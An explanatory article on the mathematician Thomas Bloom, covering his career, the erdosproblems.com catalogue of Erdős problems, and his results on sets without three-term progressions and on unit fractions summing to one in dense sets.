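# Thomas Bloom: his mathematics and the Erdős problems website

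## Education, university posts and the start of the Erdős problems website

Thomas Bloom is a British mathematician at the University of Manchester. He works in additive combinatorics and analytic number theory, neighbouring fields that study patterns in the whole numbers. He also runs erdosproblems.com, a public catalogue of questions the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Mathematicians know him chiefly for his bounds on sets with no evenly spaced triples, most of them joint work with Olof Sisask, and for a 2021 theorem about fractions. The website has reached a wider public because companies and amateurs began trying AI models on its problems in 2025.

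### Degrees and posts

Bloom studied mathematics and philosophy at Merton College, Oxford, then did a doctorate at the University of Bristol under the number theorist Trevor Wooley. His entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project dates the degree to 2014 and lists his thesis as "Quantitative topics in arithmetic combinatorics". He stayed in Bristol as a Heilbronn Research Fellow, a postdoctoral post, and in 2018 moved to Cambridge to work with Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998 partly for work in combinatorics.

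Bloom returned to Oxford in 2021. The university's page *Dr Thomas Bloom* lists him as a research fellow in the number theory group, and he wrote a paper with James Maynard on sets in which no two members differ by a perfect square. He moved to Manchester in 2024.

He holds a University Research Fellowship from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The fellowship pays early-career scientists to run their own research for several years. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom could take his to almost any university he wanted.

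### What additive combinatorics asks

Much of additive combinatorics is about which patterns a set of whole numbers must contain when only its rough size is known. On his University of Manchester staff page, Thomas Bloom writes that he likes questions that are simple to state but need ideas from several fields. His example is how large a set can get before it must contain an arithmetic progression.

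An arithmetic progression is a list of evenly spaced numbers. A three-term progression has three different members, such as 26, 29, 32. The set {1, 2, 4, 8, 9} contains no three-term progression, but adding 3 creates 1, 2, 3. As a range of whole numbers gets longer, a set that avoids these progressions must leave out a growing share of the range, and much of Bloom's research concerns how large that share must be.

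The size of an infinite set of positive whole numbers is usually measured by its density, which is the value that the share of the numbers from 1 to N lying in the set approaches as N grows. The even numbers have density one half. For some sets, such as the numbers with an odd number of digits, the share does not approach a single value. These make up 91 per cent of the numbers up to 999, 9 per cent of those up to 9,999, and 91 per cent again of those up to 99,999. The upper density of a set is the limiting upper value of the share (in symbols, the limsup of |A ∩ {1, …, N}|/N), which for this set is 10/11. The lower density is the limiting lower value, here 1/11, and a set has a density only when the two are equal.

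A unit fraction is 1 divided by a positive whole number. For example, the unit fractions 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 add up to 1. Bloom proved in 2021 that every set of positive whole numbers with positive upper density contains finitely many different numbers whose unit fractions add up to 1.

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. To prove in Lean that two even numbers have an even sum, one writes the first as a + a and the second as b + b, then derives that the total equals (a + b) + (a + b). Lean rejects the proof if the derivation has a gap. Formalisation means rewriting a statement or proof in such a language. People must still check that the Lean statement matches the question the mathematician asked, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

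### Erdős and his problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) wrote over 1,500 papers. For years he lived out of a suitcase and stayed with friends, and he posed problems in his papers and in letters to mathematicians around the world. He offered cash prizes from his own pocket for many of them, ranging from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for those he thought hard or important. In Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math*, his friend Ronald Graham recalled that Erdős would say he had thought about a nice problem for a while, did not see how to solve it, and that it might be worth $25, or possibly $100.

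The prizes were therefore rough estimates of difficulty. In an essay quoted on the website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, Erdős compared good problems to acorns. He reasoned that solving a problem that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades might require new ideas, which could lead to more general results and so to further problems.

Erdős kept no central list of his problems. Fan Chung and Graham published a survey of his problems in graph theory (the study of networks of points and lines) in 1998, and students of Chung's began turning it into a website as a summer project in 2010. According to *About this Website*, that site holds 170 problems, all on graphs. It does not include Erdős's questions in number theory, which are the closest to Bloom's work.

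### From a private list to a website

Bloom had long liked Erdős's style of question but, as he told Quanta Magazine, struggled to tell the solved problems from those that people had simply stopped thinking about. In early 2023 he started a list for his own use. He made it a website so he could read it anywhere, half expecting that nobody else would look at it. ChatGPT wrote the Python code that ran the site, which was notable for a language model at the time. Boris Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* (2025) dates the launch to around May 2023.

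Bloom also had a mathematical aim for the list. Erdős had worked without many of the techniques that number theorists now use every day, and Bloom suspected that these techniques would settle many of the obscure problems once somebody looked at them. That would leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" marking the limits of present knowledge. Under this plan, an easy solution to a forgotten problem is useful mainly because it takes the problem off the list.

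Bloom let AI write code but did not use it for the site's contents. In December 2025 a user of the Lean community's chat forum, in the thread *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026*, proposed that Bloom build AI tools into the site. Bloom declined, saying he wanted "to keep one small corner human". He said he was not using AI to collect or transcribe the problems, and certainly not to invent new ones in Erdős's manner.

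### How Bloom makes an entry

Bloom explains in the site's FAQ how he decides which questions to include. He wants all the interesting problems rather than all the problems, and he calls this aim personal and subjective. He includes a question if Erdős put it on a published list of problems or offered money for it. Any other question usually has to make sense, and hold some interest, on its own, so he leaves out remarks such as "can this be improved?" after a technical lemma.

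Bloom also lists problems that Erdős took from others and popularised, and he credits the person who first posed each one. One example is Problem 508, which is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, but not which.

Bloom often found Erdős's own wording hard to follow or too long, so he rewrites the problems in the form he finds easiest to read. A small change of words can produce a different problem, and he asks readers to tell him if he has done this by mistake. Keeping the original wording doesn't always settle which problem is meant. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that the answer to the first part of problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The answer is no for density in the plain sense, yes for upper density, and unknown for lower density. Other entries,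 such as 138, 208 and 812, contain several candidate questions. For the AI test described in that paper, Bloom had to pick one version of each, and he chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

Finished entries also have a history, and Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1103* is a short example. The problem is to determine how fast an infinite sequence of whole numbers must grow if the sum of any two terms, including a term added to itself, is squarefree. A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is squarefree, but 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 is not.

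Below the question, Bloom cites a 1981 paper as the source and reports that Erdős thought exponential growth was possible but polynomial growth probably was not. Bloom also records a side question from Erdős, who asked whether there is an infinite sequence in which every term leaves a remainder of at least 1 and less than p²/2 when divided by p², for every prime p. Two such remainders add up to less than p², so p² could never divide the sum of two terms, and all the sums would be squarefree. Erdős doubted that such a sequence existed. He said he had thought of the question while writing the paper and asked readers to forgive him if it was trivial.

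For the number 100, the prime 11 lies between √100 and √200, so its square, 121, lies between 100 and 200. Dividing 100 by 121 leaves a remainder of 100, which is more than half of 121. For every large number n, there is a prime between √n and √(2n), so no large number can belong to the sequence.

The entry then gives the best known bounds. Van Doorn and Tao (2025) showed in *Growth rates of sequences governed by the squarefree properties of their translates* that the j-th term must exceed 0.24 j^(4/3). But Sergei Konyagin had already obtained a better exponent, about 15/11, in 2004 while studying the finite version of the problem. Benjamin Bedert supplied references on such sets and is acknowledged in both the entry and the paper.

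The last item is the problem's status. Problem 1103 is labelled "open", with a note that no finite computation can settle it and a warning that the label reflects only what Bloom currently believes. The site separately marks open problems that a finite computation could settle, for instance because a single counterexample would refute the conjecture. It divides solved problems into proved, disproved and otherwise solved, the last being for questions like "how fast must it grow?" that have no yes-or-no answer.

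Where Erdős offered a prize for a problem, Bloom lists the highest sum on record. The Combinatorics Foundation, which Steve Butler administers, pays the prize only after a reputable journal has published the solution.

### Growth, and the comments of August 2025

The site opened with a couple of hundred problems. Its first large audience probably came through Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of the best-known living mathematicians. He announced it on his blog in a post that TagTeam, an archive of web feeds at Harvard, dates to 19 April 2024. According to a summary by Best of AI, Erdős had given Tao one of the site's problems, number 587, which Nguyen and Vu solved in 2010.

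By the end of August 2025, when Tao wrote *A crowdsourced project to link up erdosproblems.com to the OEIS*, the site held nearly a thousand problems, about a third of them solved. The OEIS is an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, where readers can search for a sequence by its first few terms to find earlier work on it. Quanta Magazine counts 111 problems that changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, an average of between five and six a month. Some of these changed status because someone rediscovered a proof that was already years old.

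Epoch AI reported 1,217 problems, 652 of them open, as of 1 September 2026. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* lists 1,221 problems in a snapshot of 17 October, with 576 resolved and 645 open or unresolved. That count was probably soon out of date, because OpenAI released more than 700 proofs the same month. By the end of October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed solutions to 17 of the 68 hard problems that Bloom had picked out as open in August.

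For the first two years, visitors could only read the site, and those who noticed a mistake or knew of a relevant paper emailed Bloom. In August 2025 some colleagues suggested that he let visitors comment under each problem, and he quickly added the function, again with code from ChatGPT. Most problems drew at most one comment, such as an example or a complaint that the problem looked hard, but a few drew long exchanges between people who had never met.

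### Problem 1102

Wouter van Doorn works for a company that provides customer service for other companies. About ten years earlier he had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics at KU Leuven in Belgium. In October 2025 he left the first comment under problem 1102, and in early November he posted progress he had made without AI. Later that day Terence Tao replied that the argument had a flaw. After a back-and-forth in which van Doorn defended his reasoning, Tao conceded that it worked. They went on to write the paper on squarefree numbers together.

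The problem comes from the same 1981 paper as problem 1103. Erdős defined two properties of a sequence A of whole numbers. It has property P if, for every n, only finitely many terms a make n + a squarefree. It has property Q if there are infinitely many n for which n + a is squarefree for every term a smaller than n. He asked how fast such sequences must grow, and guessed that a sequence with property P "must increase fairly fast".

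Van Doorn and Tao proved that it need not. A sequence with property P must have density zero, but its density can fall to zero as slowly as one likes. Their construction imposes one condition after another on the terms:

- a + 1 must be divisible by 4, the square of the first prime;
- a + 2 must be divisible by 9, the square of the second;
- a + 3 must be divisible by 25, and so on through the primes.

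By the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result on combining remainders, one number in every 4 meets the first condition, one in every 36 meets the first two (7, 43, 79, …) and one in every 900 meets the first three. The terms of the sequence need to meet only the first condition for as long as one likes, then the first two, then the first three, so the sequence can thin out as slowly as one wants. Each condition stays in force once it is introduced. For any n, all terms a from some point on therefore satisfy the n-th condition, so the square of the n-th prime divides n + a and the sum is not squarefree, as property P requires.

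A sequence with property Q can even be dense. It must miss at least one remainder on division by 4, at least one on division by 9, and so on for the square of every prime. If it included all four remainders on division by 4, then for every large n some sum n + a would be a multiple of 4. The missing remainders limit its upper density to the product of 1 − 1/p² over all primes p, which equals 6/π², or about 0.61. This is also the density of the squarefree numbers, and van Doorn and Tao built a sequence with property Q that attains it.

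Van Doorn and Tao published the paper in the journal *Acta Arithmetica* in July 2026 and thanked Bloom for the website where they had found the problems. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1102* also states the results in Lean, where "A has density zero" becomes the claim that the j-th term divided by j tends to infinity. Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that the collaboration could not have happened without the site and its comments. He said that he used to struggle with mathematics alone in his room, and that people now write to ask whether he would like to think about something with them.

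## Bounding sets that contain no three-term progression

In 1936 Erdős and Pál Turán asked how large a set of numbers from 1 to N can be if it contains no three-term progression. Mathematicians call this maximum size r₃(N). For example, r₃(14) = 8, and {1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14} is a set of that size. To find how fast r₃(N) grows with N, they look for lower and upper bounds that match. A large progression-free set gives a lower bound, and a proof that every set above a certain size contains a progression gives an upper bound.

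### Large sets without progressions

If one subtracts 1 from each member of the eight-element set and writes the results in base 3, they are 0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110 and 111, with no digit 2. Suppose z is halfway between x and y, so that x + y = 2z, and all three numbers have only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3. Then 2z has only the digits 0 and 2. Adding x and y involves no carrying, so both have a 0 wherever the sum has a 0, and both have a 1 wherever it has a 2. Therefore x and y are equal and can't be the ends of a progression. This pattern gives 2^k members among the first 3^k numbers, or about N^0.63 of the numbers up to N.

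Felix Behrend found much larger sets in 1946. He took points with whole-number coordinates on a sphere in many dimensions and read their coordinates as the digits of a number. In three dimensions, for instance, the points whose coordinates are 0, 1 and 2 in some order give 12, 21, 102, 120, 201 and 210. These points lie on one sphere because the squares of their coordinates always add up to 5. The digits are small enough that adding two of these numbers involves no carrying, so a three-term progression among them would give three evenly spaced points on a straight line, all on the sphere. This is impossible because a straight line meets a sphere in at most two points.

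With about √(log N) digits, this method gives a progression-free set of at least N/exp(C√(log N)) numbers up to N, which is more than N^0.99 for large N. Here and below, C and c are positive constants that may differ between bounds, and log is the natural logarithm. Later work has improved only the constant and smaller factors in Behrend's formula.

### Roth's theorem and the density increment

Klaus Roth proved in 1953 that r₃(N) is at most CN/log log N. The share of {1, …, N} that a progression-free set can fill therefore shrinks to zero as N grows, so every set with positive upper density contains a three-term progression. Nearly all later upper bounds, including Bloom's, use the density increment method that Roth introduced.

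The eight-element set shows how the method works. It fills 8 of the 14 places, or 57 per cent, but contains no multiples of 3. It contains four of the five numbers 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, or 80 per cent. Renumbering those five places from 1 to 5 turns the members into 1, 2, 4 and 5, which still contain no three-term progression because renumbering keeps evenly spaced numbers evenly spaced. The set contains both places 1 and 4 of the new list, so its density there is 100 per cent, the maximum. If three places had been left at this density, they would have formed a progression.

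Roth proved that every progression-free set has a bias of this kind, as long as N is large enough for the set's density. He detected the bias with Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient corresponds to a way of winding the number line round a circle, for example so that every third number lands on the same point. If a weight is placed where each member of the set lands, the coefficient measures how far the weights' centre of gravity is from the centre of the circle. It is close to zero if the members are spread evenly round the circle.

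The calculation is easiest in a model setting, which Bloom and Sisask (2020), in *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier in Roth's Theorem on Arithmetic Progressions*, use to explain their own proof. Replace the whole numbers by strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and add strings digit by digit without carrying. Let α be the density of a set of strings, and let T be the chance that x, x + d and x + 2d all belong to it when x and d are random strings. Then

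T = α³ + the sum of the cubes of all the Fourier coefficients except the trivial one.

A random set has T close to α³. If T is less than half of that, the cubes must add up to at least α³/2 in size. But the squares of the coefficients add up to only α, so at least one coefficient must have size at least α²/2.

A large coefficient means that the set's members cluster towards one side of the circle. The numbers that land on that side can be split into long progressions, and the set has density at least α + cα² on at least one of them. The argument can then be repeated on that progression.

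At this rate the density doubles after about 1/(cα) steps, doubles again in half as many, and would pass 1 after a constant times 1/α steps. In the whole numbers, each step may shorten the available stretch from length N to about √N, which halves log N. If log N is larger than about 2^(C/α), the stretch stays long enough for the density to pass 1, which is impossible. So log N is at most about 2^(C/α), which rearranges to Roth's bound α ≤ C/log log N.

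### Bloom's bounds up to N/log N

To improve on Roth's bound, one has to raise the density faster or lose less room at each step. Bloom and Sisask's *Logarithmic bounds for Roth's theorem via almost-periodicity* (2019) traces the progress. Roger Heath-Brown and Endre Szemerédi replaced log log N by a small power of log N. Jean Bourgain raised that power to almost 1/2 and later to almost 2/3, and Tom Sanders raised it to almost 3/4 and then almost 1. In Quanta Magazine's *Surprise Computer Science Proof Stuns Mathematicians* (2023), the mathematician Ben Green described such steps as "in hindsight, fairly incremental improvements by a large number of really famous mathematicians".

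Bourgain's main change was to look for extra density on Bohr sets instead of progressions. A Bohr set consists of the numbers that land close to the starting point on several circles at once. Each extra circle makes the set smaller, which limits how many the argument can add. As a rough rule, if each step multiplies the density by 1 + δ and adds d circles, the argument works as long as log N is larger than d/δ². A single large Fourier coefficient gives δ = α with d = 1, so the argument works when log N is larger than 1/α², which explains Bourgain's exponent of 1/2.

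In 2016 Bloom proved

r₃(N) ≤ CN(log log N)⁴/log N.

Sanders's best bound had a sixth power where Bloom's has a fourth. Bloom studied the large Fourier coefficients together. He showed that many of their frequencies are sums of a few of the others, so a Bohr set with relatively few circles captures many coefficients. About 1/α circles are then enough to raise the density by a fixed factor. By the rule above, the total is also about 1/α, which gives N/log N apart from the smaller factors.

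In their 2019 paper, Bloom and Sisask proved that r₃(N) ≤ N/(log N)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as N grows. This is no stronger than Bloom's 2016 bound, but the proof is simpler and hardly uses Fourier coefficients. It relies on almost-periodicity, a technique Sisask had developed with Ernie Croot. Croot and Sisask had shown that the number of ways to write x as a sum of two members of a given set hardly changes, on average, when one shifts x by an element of a suitable Bohr set.

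Bloom and Sisask then distinguish two cases. If some sums are unusually common, they remain common after averaging over the Bohr set, which is only possible if the original set is denser on a shifted copy of the Bohr set. If no sums are unusually common, averaging barely changes the number of progressions, so the shortage remains and also forces a higher density somewhere.

### Why the next power of log N mattered

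By this time there were several different proofs of a bound close to N/log N, and none went past it. In 2020 Bloom and Sisask proved

r₃(N) ≤ CN/(log N)^(1+c).

This settled the first case of a conjecture of Erdős, which is Problem 3 on Bloom's website. The conjecture is that if the reciprocals of a set of positive whole numbers have an infinite sum, the set contains arithmetic progressions of every length. According to MathWorld's *Erdős-Turán Conjecture*, Erdős offered $3,000 for a proof.

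To derive the three-term case from the bound, we split a set with no three-term progression into blocks, where block k contains the members greater than 2^k and at most 2^(k+1). Block k lies within 2^k consecutive integers, so it has at most r₃(2^k) members. Since log(2^k) is a constant times k, this is at most C·2^k/k^(1+c). Each member's reciprocal is less than 1/2^k, so the reciprocals in block k sum to at most C/k^(1+c).

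The sum of 1/k^(1+c) over all k is finite for any positive c. The reciprocals of a progression-free set therefore have a finite sum, so a set whose reciprocals have an infinite sum must contain a three-term progression. It must contain infinitely many, because deleting the members of finitely many progressions would leave the sum infinite. With N/log N, the same calculation gives only C/k for each block, and the sum of 1/k is infinite, so the calculation does not show that the reciprocals of a progression-free set have a finite sum.

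Bloom and Sisask roughly estimate the constant c in the 2020 theorem at 2^(−2^(2^1000)). This is so small that (log N)^c is practically 1 for any N that one could write down. The sum of 1/k^(1+c) is about 1/c, which is too large to write out in digits, but it is finite, and that is enough for the conjecture.

The theorem also gives a new proof that the primes contain infinitely many three-term progressions, such as 17, 23, 29. Johannes van der Corput proved this in the 1930s using detailed knowledge of how primes are distributed. It now follows from how many primes there are, because the sum of their reciprocals is infinite. Sanders said in Quanta Magazine's *Landmark Math Proof Clears Hurdle in Top Erdős Conjecture* that this would hold "even if the primes had a completely different structure".

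### How the 2020 proof works

Michael Bateman and Nets Katz had already passed the corresponding barrier in the model setting of digit strings. They proved in 2012 that a progression-free set contains at most C·3^n/n^(1+c) of the 3^n strings. Bloom and Sisask acknowledged a "huge debt" to them. The difficulty was carrying the idea over to whole numbers.

In the proof, Bloom and Sisask study the spectrum, the collection of frequencies at which the set has a large Fourier coefficient. In the hardest case the spectrum contains about 1/α³ frequencies, each with a coefficient of about α². They ask how often two of these frequencies have the same sum as two others. If this happens often, a few frequencies generate many of the rest, and the method of Bloom's 2016 paper gives a better density increment than before.

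If it happens rarely, they follow Bateman and Katz in comparing sums of two frequencies with sums of four. Coincidences among sums of four are almost as rare as they can be, given the number among sums of two. Bateman and Katz had discovered that a spectrum with this property must contain clusters in which very few frequencies generate all the others.

In the worst case a cluster has only about 1/α frequencies. Bateman and Katz used such clusters to find one coefficient that was larger than the rest by some factor K, which gives δ = Kα for a single circle. For digit strings the total loss is d/δ, or 1/(Kα), which is less than 1/α. But Bohr sets are only approximately closed under addition, and correcting for this at each step raises the loss in the whole numbers to d/δ². With K only slightly larger than 1, that is close to 1/α², which is much too large.

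Bloom and Sisask's new step, spectral boosting, gets a larger density increase from the whole cluster. They proved that if the frequencies in a cluster have this much additive structure, the coefficients on some shifted copy of the cluster must average about α^(3/2) instead of α². If α is 1/100, a cluster of 100 frequencies with coefficients of 1/10,000 raises the density by roughly 1 per cent of its value. Coefficients of 1/1,000 raise it by roughly 100 per cent, with about the same number of circles.

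The boosting argument shows that the density on some piece is far from α, but that density could be far below α. Bloom and Sisask used almost-periodicity again to obtain an increase. The first version of the paper was 77 pages long.

### Kelley and Meka's shorter route

In 2023 the computer scientists Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka proved

r₃(N) ≤ N/exp(c(log N)^(1/12)).

The denominator eventually exceeds every power of log N, so this is much stronger than the 2020 bound for large N. But with c = 1, the denominator overtakes log N itself only when N has about 4 × 10^19 digits.

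Kelley and Meka also used a density increment, but found it by a different route. Bloom and Sisask (2023), in *The Kelley–Meka bounds for sets free of three-term arithmetic progressions*, break the argument into five steps:

1. For each number, count the ways of writing it as a difference of two members of the set. If the set has too few progressions, many of these counts are far from their average. Raising the deviations to a power p, about log(1/α), makes this visible.
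2. Show that some differences must be clearly too common. Deviations in the other direction, differences that are too rare, would be of no use.
3. Take about p random shifts of the set and keep only the numbers that belong to all of them. If one difference is twice as common as another, a pair with that difference is 2^p times as likely to survive. Almost all the surviving pairs therefore have common differences. This step is called sifting.
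4. Use almost-periodicity to replace the survivors by a Bohr set.
5. Conclude that the original set is denser, by a fixed factor, on a shifted copy of that Bohr set.

The number of circles needed is now a power of log(1/α) instead of 1/α. For α = 1/1,000,000, log(1/α) is only about 14. By the end of the argument, the Bohr set still contains at least N·exp(−C(log(1/α))^12) numbers. A progression-free set can exist only if log N is at most about (log(1/α))^12, and solving for α gives the exponent 1/12.

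Bloom and Sisask had come close to this argument. Their 2019 proof amounts to steps 1, 4 and 5, and in 2020 they added the elaborate analysis of the spectrum. They called it "incredible" that steps 2 and 3, which take a couple of pages to prove, did so much better than that analysis.

Bloom and Sisask credited Kelley and Meka with all the main ideas. They showed that ordinary Bohr sets are enough for the whole numbers. Kelley and Meka had used a special construction and asked whether it could be avoided. This also gave a better result on the related problem of finding long progressions among the sums of three members of a set. Later in 2023, Bloom and Sisask made the almost-periodicity step more efficient and raised the exponent from 1/12 to 1/9.

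### The remaining gap

Bloom and Sisask thought that 1/7 was the natural limit of these methods and that going further would require significant new ideas. In March 2026 Rushil Raghavan, at the University of California, Los Angeles, reached every exponent below 1/6 in *Improved Bounds for 3-Progressions* (Raghavan 2026). He followed up Bloom and Sisask's remark about where the almost-periodicity step was wasteful. He repeats the sifting for as long as it makes the surviving differences at least twice as common. This can happen only about log(1/α) times, and what remains makes the next step more efficient. He also keeps closer control of how quickly the Bohr sets shrink.

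The table compares the bounds when log N is 1,000,000, so that N has about 434,000 digits. It leaves out constants and smaller factors, so the shares show only the effect of the exponents.

| Result | Exponent of log N | Share of {1, …, N} |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and Meka, upper bound | 1/12 | 1 in 24 |
| Bloom and Sisask, upper bound | 1/9 | 1 in 104 |
| Raghavan, upper bound | 1/6 | 1 in 22,000 |
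| Behrend, lower bound | 1/2 | 1 in 10^434 |

Most of the gap therefore remains. Many mathematicians suspect that Behrend's sets are close to the largest possible, but Bloom and Sisask estimated that density increments with Bohr sets could not give an exponent above 1/3, or perhaps even 1/4. If they are right, proving a bound that matches Behrend's will need a different method.

Problem 3 also covers longer progressions, for which the upper bounds were much weaker. Quanta Magazine's *Grad Students Find Inevitable Patterns in Big Sets of Numbers* (2024) describes how James Leng, Ashwin Sah and Mehtaab Sawhney improved them for every length from five terms up. Their bound is N/exp((log log N)^c), where c is less than 1 and depends on the length. Since log N equals exp(log log N), this bound is weaker than N/log N, and the block argument does not work. MathWorld lists the full conjecture as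 open, citing Bloom's entry as of 1 October 2026.

Five days later OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased AI model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists a group of papers under the title "Erdős's reciprocal-sum conjecture and quasipolynomial Szemerédi bounds". Szemerédi's theorem extends Roth's to progressions of any length, and "quasipolynomial" refers to bounds of the Kelley–Meka kind. If such a bound held for every length, the reciprocals in block k would add up to far less than 1/k², which would prove all of problem 3.

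*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents 63 per cent of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27 per cent as special cases, and that 42 per cent came with complete Lean proofs. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. Later that month, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite the papers and fill in missing citations, in *oai-math-revised* (2026).

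## Finding unit fractions that add up to one in any dense set

The reciprocals of 2, 3 and 6 add up to 1, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the 1970s Erdős and Ronald Graham asked how hard it is to build a set of whole numbers that contains no such group. The even numbers contain one, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 1. So do the odd numbers from 3 upwards, though it has more members:

1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11 + 1/15 + 1/35 + 1/45 + 1/231 = 1.

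Erdős and Graham conjectured that every set of positive density contains such a group, even if the set contains only 0.001 per cent of the whole numbers. This is Problem 298 on Bloom's website. Bloom proved it in *On a density conjecture about unit fractions* (December 2021) for every set of positive upper density, including sets with no density in the ordinary sense.

The theorem also answers a related question, stated in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 299*, about whether an infinite sequence with bounded gaps can avoid containing a finite group of numbers whose reciprocals add up to one. It cannot, because bounded gaps give the sequence positive upper density. If the gaps never exceed 1,000, for example, the sequence includes at least about one number in every 1,000.

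### Croot's colouring theorem

In 2003, Ernie Croot proved a related conjecture of Erdős and Graham. It states that if each whole number from 2 upwards is given one of finitely many colours, there is a finite set of numbers of the same colour whose reciprocals add up to 1.

Bloom's theorem implies Croot's. With ten colours, for every N, at least one colour covers at least a tenth of the numbers up to N. Some colour must do so for infinitely many N, which gives it an upper density of at least 1/10, so Bloom's theorem applies to it. Croot's theorem does not imply Bloom's. If we paint a particular set red and all other numbers blue, Croot's theorem guarantees a group in one of the two colours, but that colour might be blue.

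### Why large primes cause trouble

A group of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to 1 can't contain exactly one multiple of 7. If 14 were the only one, 1/14 would equal 1 minus the other reciprocals. None of those has a denominator divisible by 7, so the difference doesn't either, and it can't be 1/14. Several multiples of 7 can appear together only if the 7 cancels when their reciprocals are added, as in 1/21 + 1/28 = 1/12.

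The same argument works for every prime, so no group of different primes has reciprocals adding up to 1. The reciprocals of all the primes have an infinite sum, so this condition, which is the one Problem 3 assumes, is not enough to guarantee a group whose reciprocals add up to 1.

For a larger prime p to cancel, the group must include larger multiples of it. Taking out the factor 1/p leaves a sum of some of the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and p must divide the numerator of that sum. The fractions from 1 to 1/12 add up to 86,021/27,720, and leaving some out only makes the numerator smaller. A prime above 86,021 therefore can't cancel among its first twelve multiples, so the group must include 13p or a larger multiple of p. In general, the largest multiple must be at least cp log p for some positive constant c.

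Croot avoided the problem by using only numbers n that have no prime-power divisor above roughly n^(1/4). For a number near a trillion, the limit is about 1,000. He proved that any finite set of such numbers whose reciprocals total more than 6 has a subset whose reciprocals add up to 1. These numbers are common enough that some colour always has enough of them. But only about one whole number in 200 has no prime factor above its fourth root, and a dense set can leave out all of them.

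### From a reading group to a proof

In September 2021, a reading group at Oxford asked Bloom to present Croot's paper. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Math's 'Oldest Problem Ever' Gets a New Answer* (2022), that while preparing he noticed the method was stronger than it first seemed. He "played around for a few weeks" and proved the theorem. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, had considered the problem "an impossible question that no one in their right mind could possibly ever do".

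Croot had suggested in his doctoral thesis that one might raise the limit from n^(1/4) to nearly n, which would include almost every whole number. He told Quanta Magazine that the restriction was "something I couldn't quite get around", but Bloom found a way to raise the limit.

### Which numbers Bloom discards

Let δ be the upper density of the set. There are arbitrarily large N for which the set fills at least δ/2 of the numbers up to N. From these members Bloom discards:

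- numbers much smaller than N, below N^(1−1/log log N);
- numbers with a prime-power divisor above N^(1−6/log log N);
- numbers with far too few or too many different prime factors, where the usual count is about log log N;
- numbers that lack two prime factors in a fixed range from y to z, one more than four times the other.

The ends of the range, y and z, depend only on δ. Bloom makes the range wide enough that the last condition removes at most δ/8 of the numbers up to N. The other conditions remove a share that tends to zero as N grows, so for large N the remaining members of the set make up at least δ/4 of the numbers up to N. The share removed by the other conditions falls slowly, roughly like 1/log log N, and log log N reaches 100 only when N has about 10^43 digits.

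Bloom's main technical proposition is that such a collection contains a group whose reciprocals add up to 1/d, for some whole number d between y and z, as long as the reciprocals of the whole collection total slightly more than 2/y. The group is finite, so removing it doesn't change the original set's upper density. Bloom can therefore keep finding new groups, using larger N if necessary. There are only finitely many possible values of d, so eventually some d comes up d times. Those d groups don't overlap, and together their reciprocals add up to 1.

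For example, 1/3, 1/4 + 1/12 and 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/15 each equal one third, so the reciprocals of 3, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15 add up to one. "You're not finding 1 honestly," Bloom told Quanta Magazine, because this method reaches one by combining smaller sums.

### Counting the solutions

To prove the proposition, Bloom removes members until the reciprocals of the remaining set A total just under 2/d. For any group of numbers from A, d times the sum of their reciprocals is then at least 0 and less than 2, so it is a whole number only if the group is empty or the reciprocals add up to exactly 1/d. Bloom therefore has to count the groups that give a whole number.

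He does this with the circle method, a standard technique of analytic number theory. Let Q be the lowest common multiple of the members of A, so that each result is a fraction with denominator Q. For each h from 0 to Q − 1, go round a circle h times that fraction of a full turn and mark where you stop. If the fraction is a whole number, all Q marks are at the starting point. Otherwise they are spread evenly round the circle and their average is the centre. Write e(x) for the point reached after x turns, as a complex number. The number of groups that give a whole number, including the empty one, is then

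(1/Q) × the sum over h of the product over n in A of (1 + e(dh/n)).

In each factor, the 1 corresponds to leaving n out of the group and e(dh/n) to putting it in.

The term with h = 0 is 2^|A|/Q, where |A| is the number of members of A. This is the expected count if each of the 2^|A| groups had a 1 in Q chance of giving a whole number. Bloom has discarded the large prime powers that would make Q too big, so he can show that Q is at most 2^(|A|/2), which makes this term at least 2^(|A|/2). He must then check that the other terms don't cancel it.

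The values of h for which dh is close to a multiple of Q make a nonnegative total contribution. For any other h, the factor for n is close to its maximum size, 2, only if dh is close to a multiple of n, so the product can be large only if a short interval around dh contains multiples of nearly all members of A.

Bloom wants a single number x in that interval to be divisible by all the responsible prime powers, because the values of h for which this happens are too rare to matter. Each prime power that is not responsible increases the number of possible values of h by a factor of at most N, but it shrinks the product by a factor of at least N⁴.

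To find x, Bloom gives each prime power q a weight of 1/q. The weights of all prime powers up to N total about log log N, and the prime powers dividing each candidate for x account for at least 35 per cent of that total. Any two candidates share little weight, because a prime power dividing both also divides their difference, which is too small to have many prime factors. Three candidates would therefore need more than the total weight, so there can be at most two.

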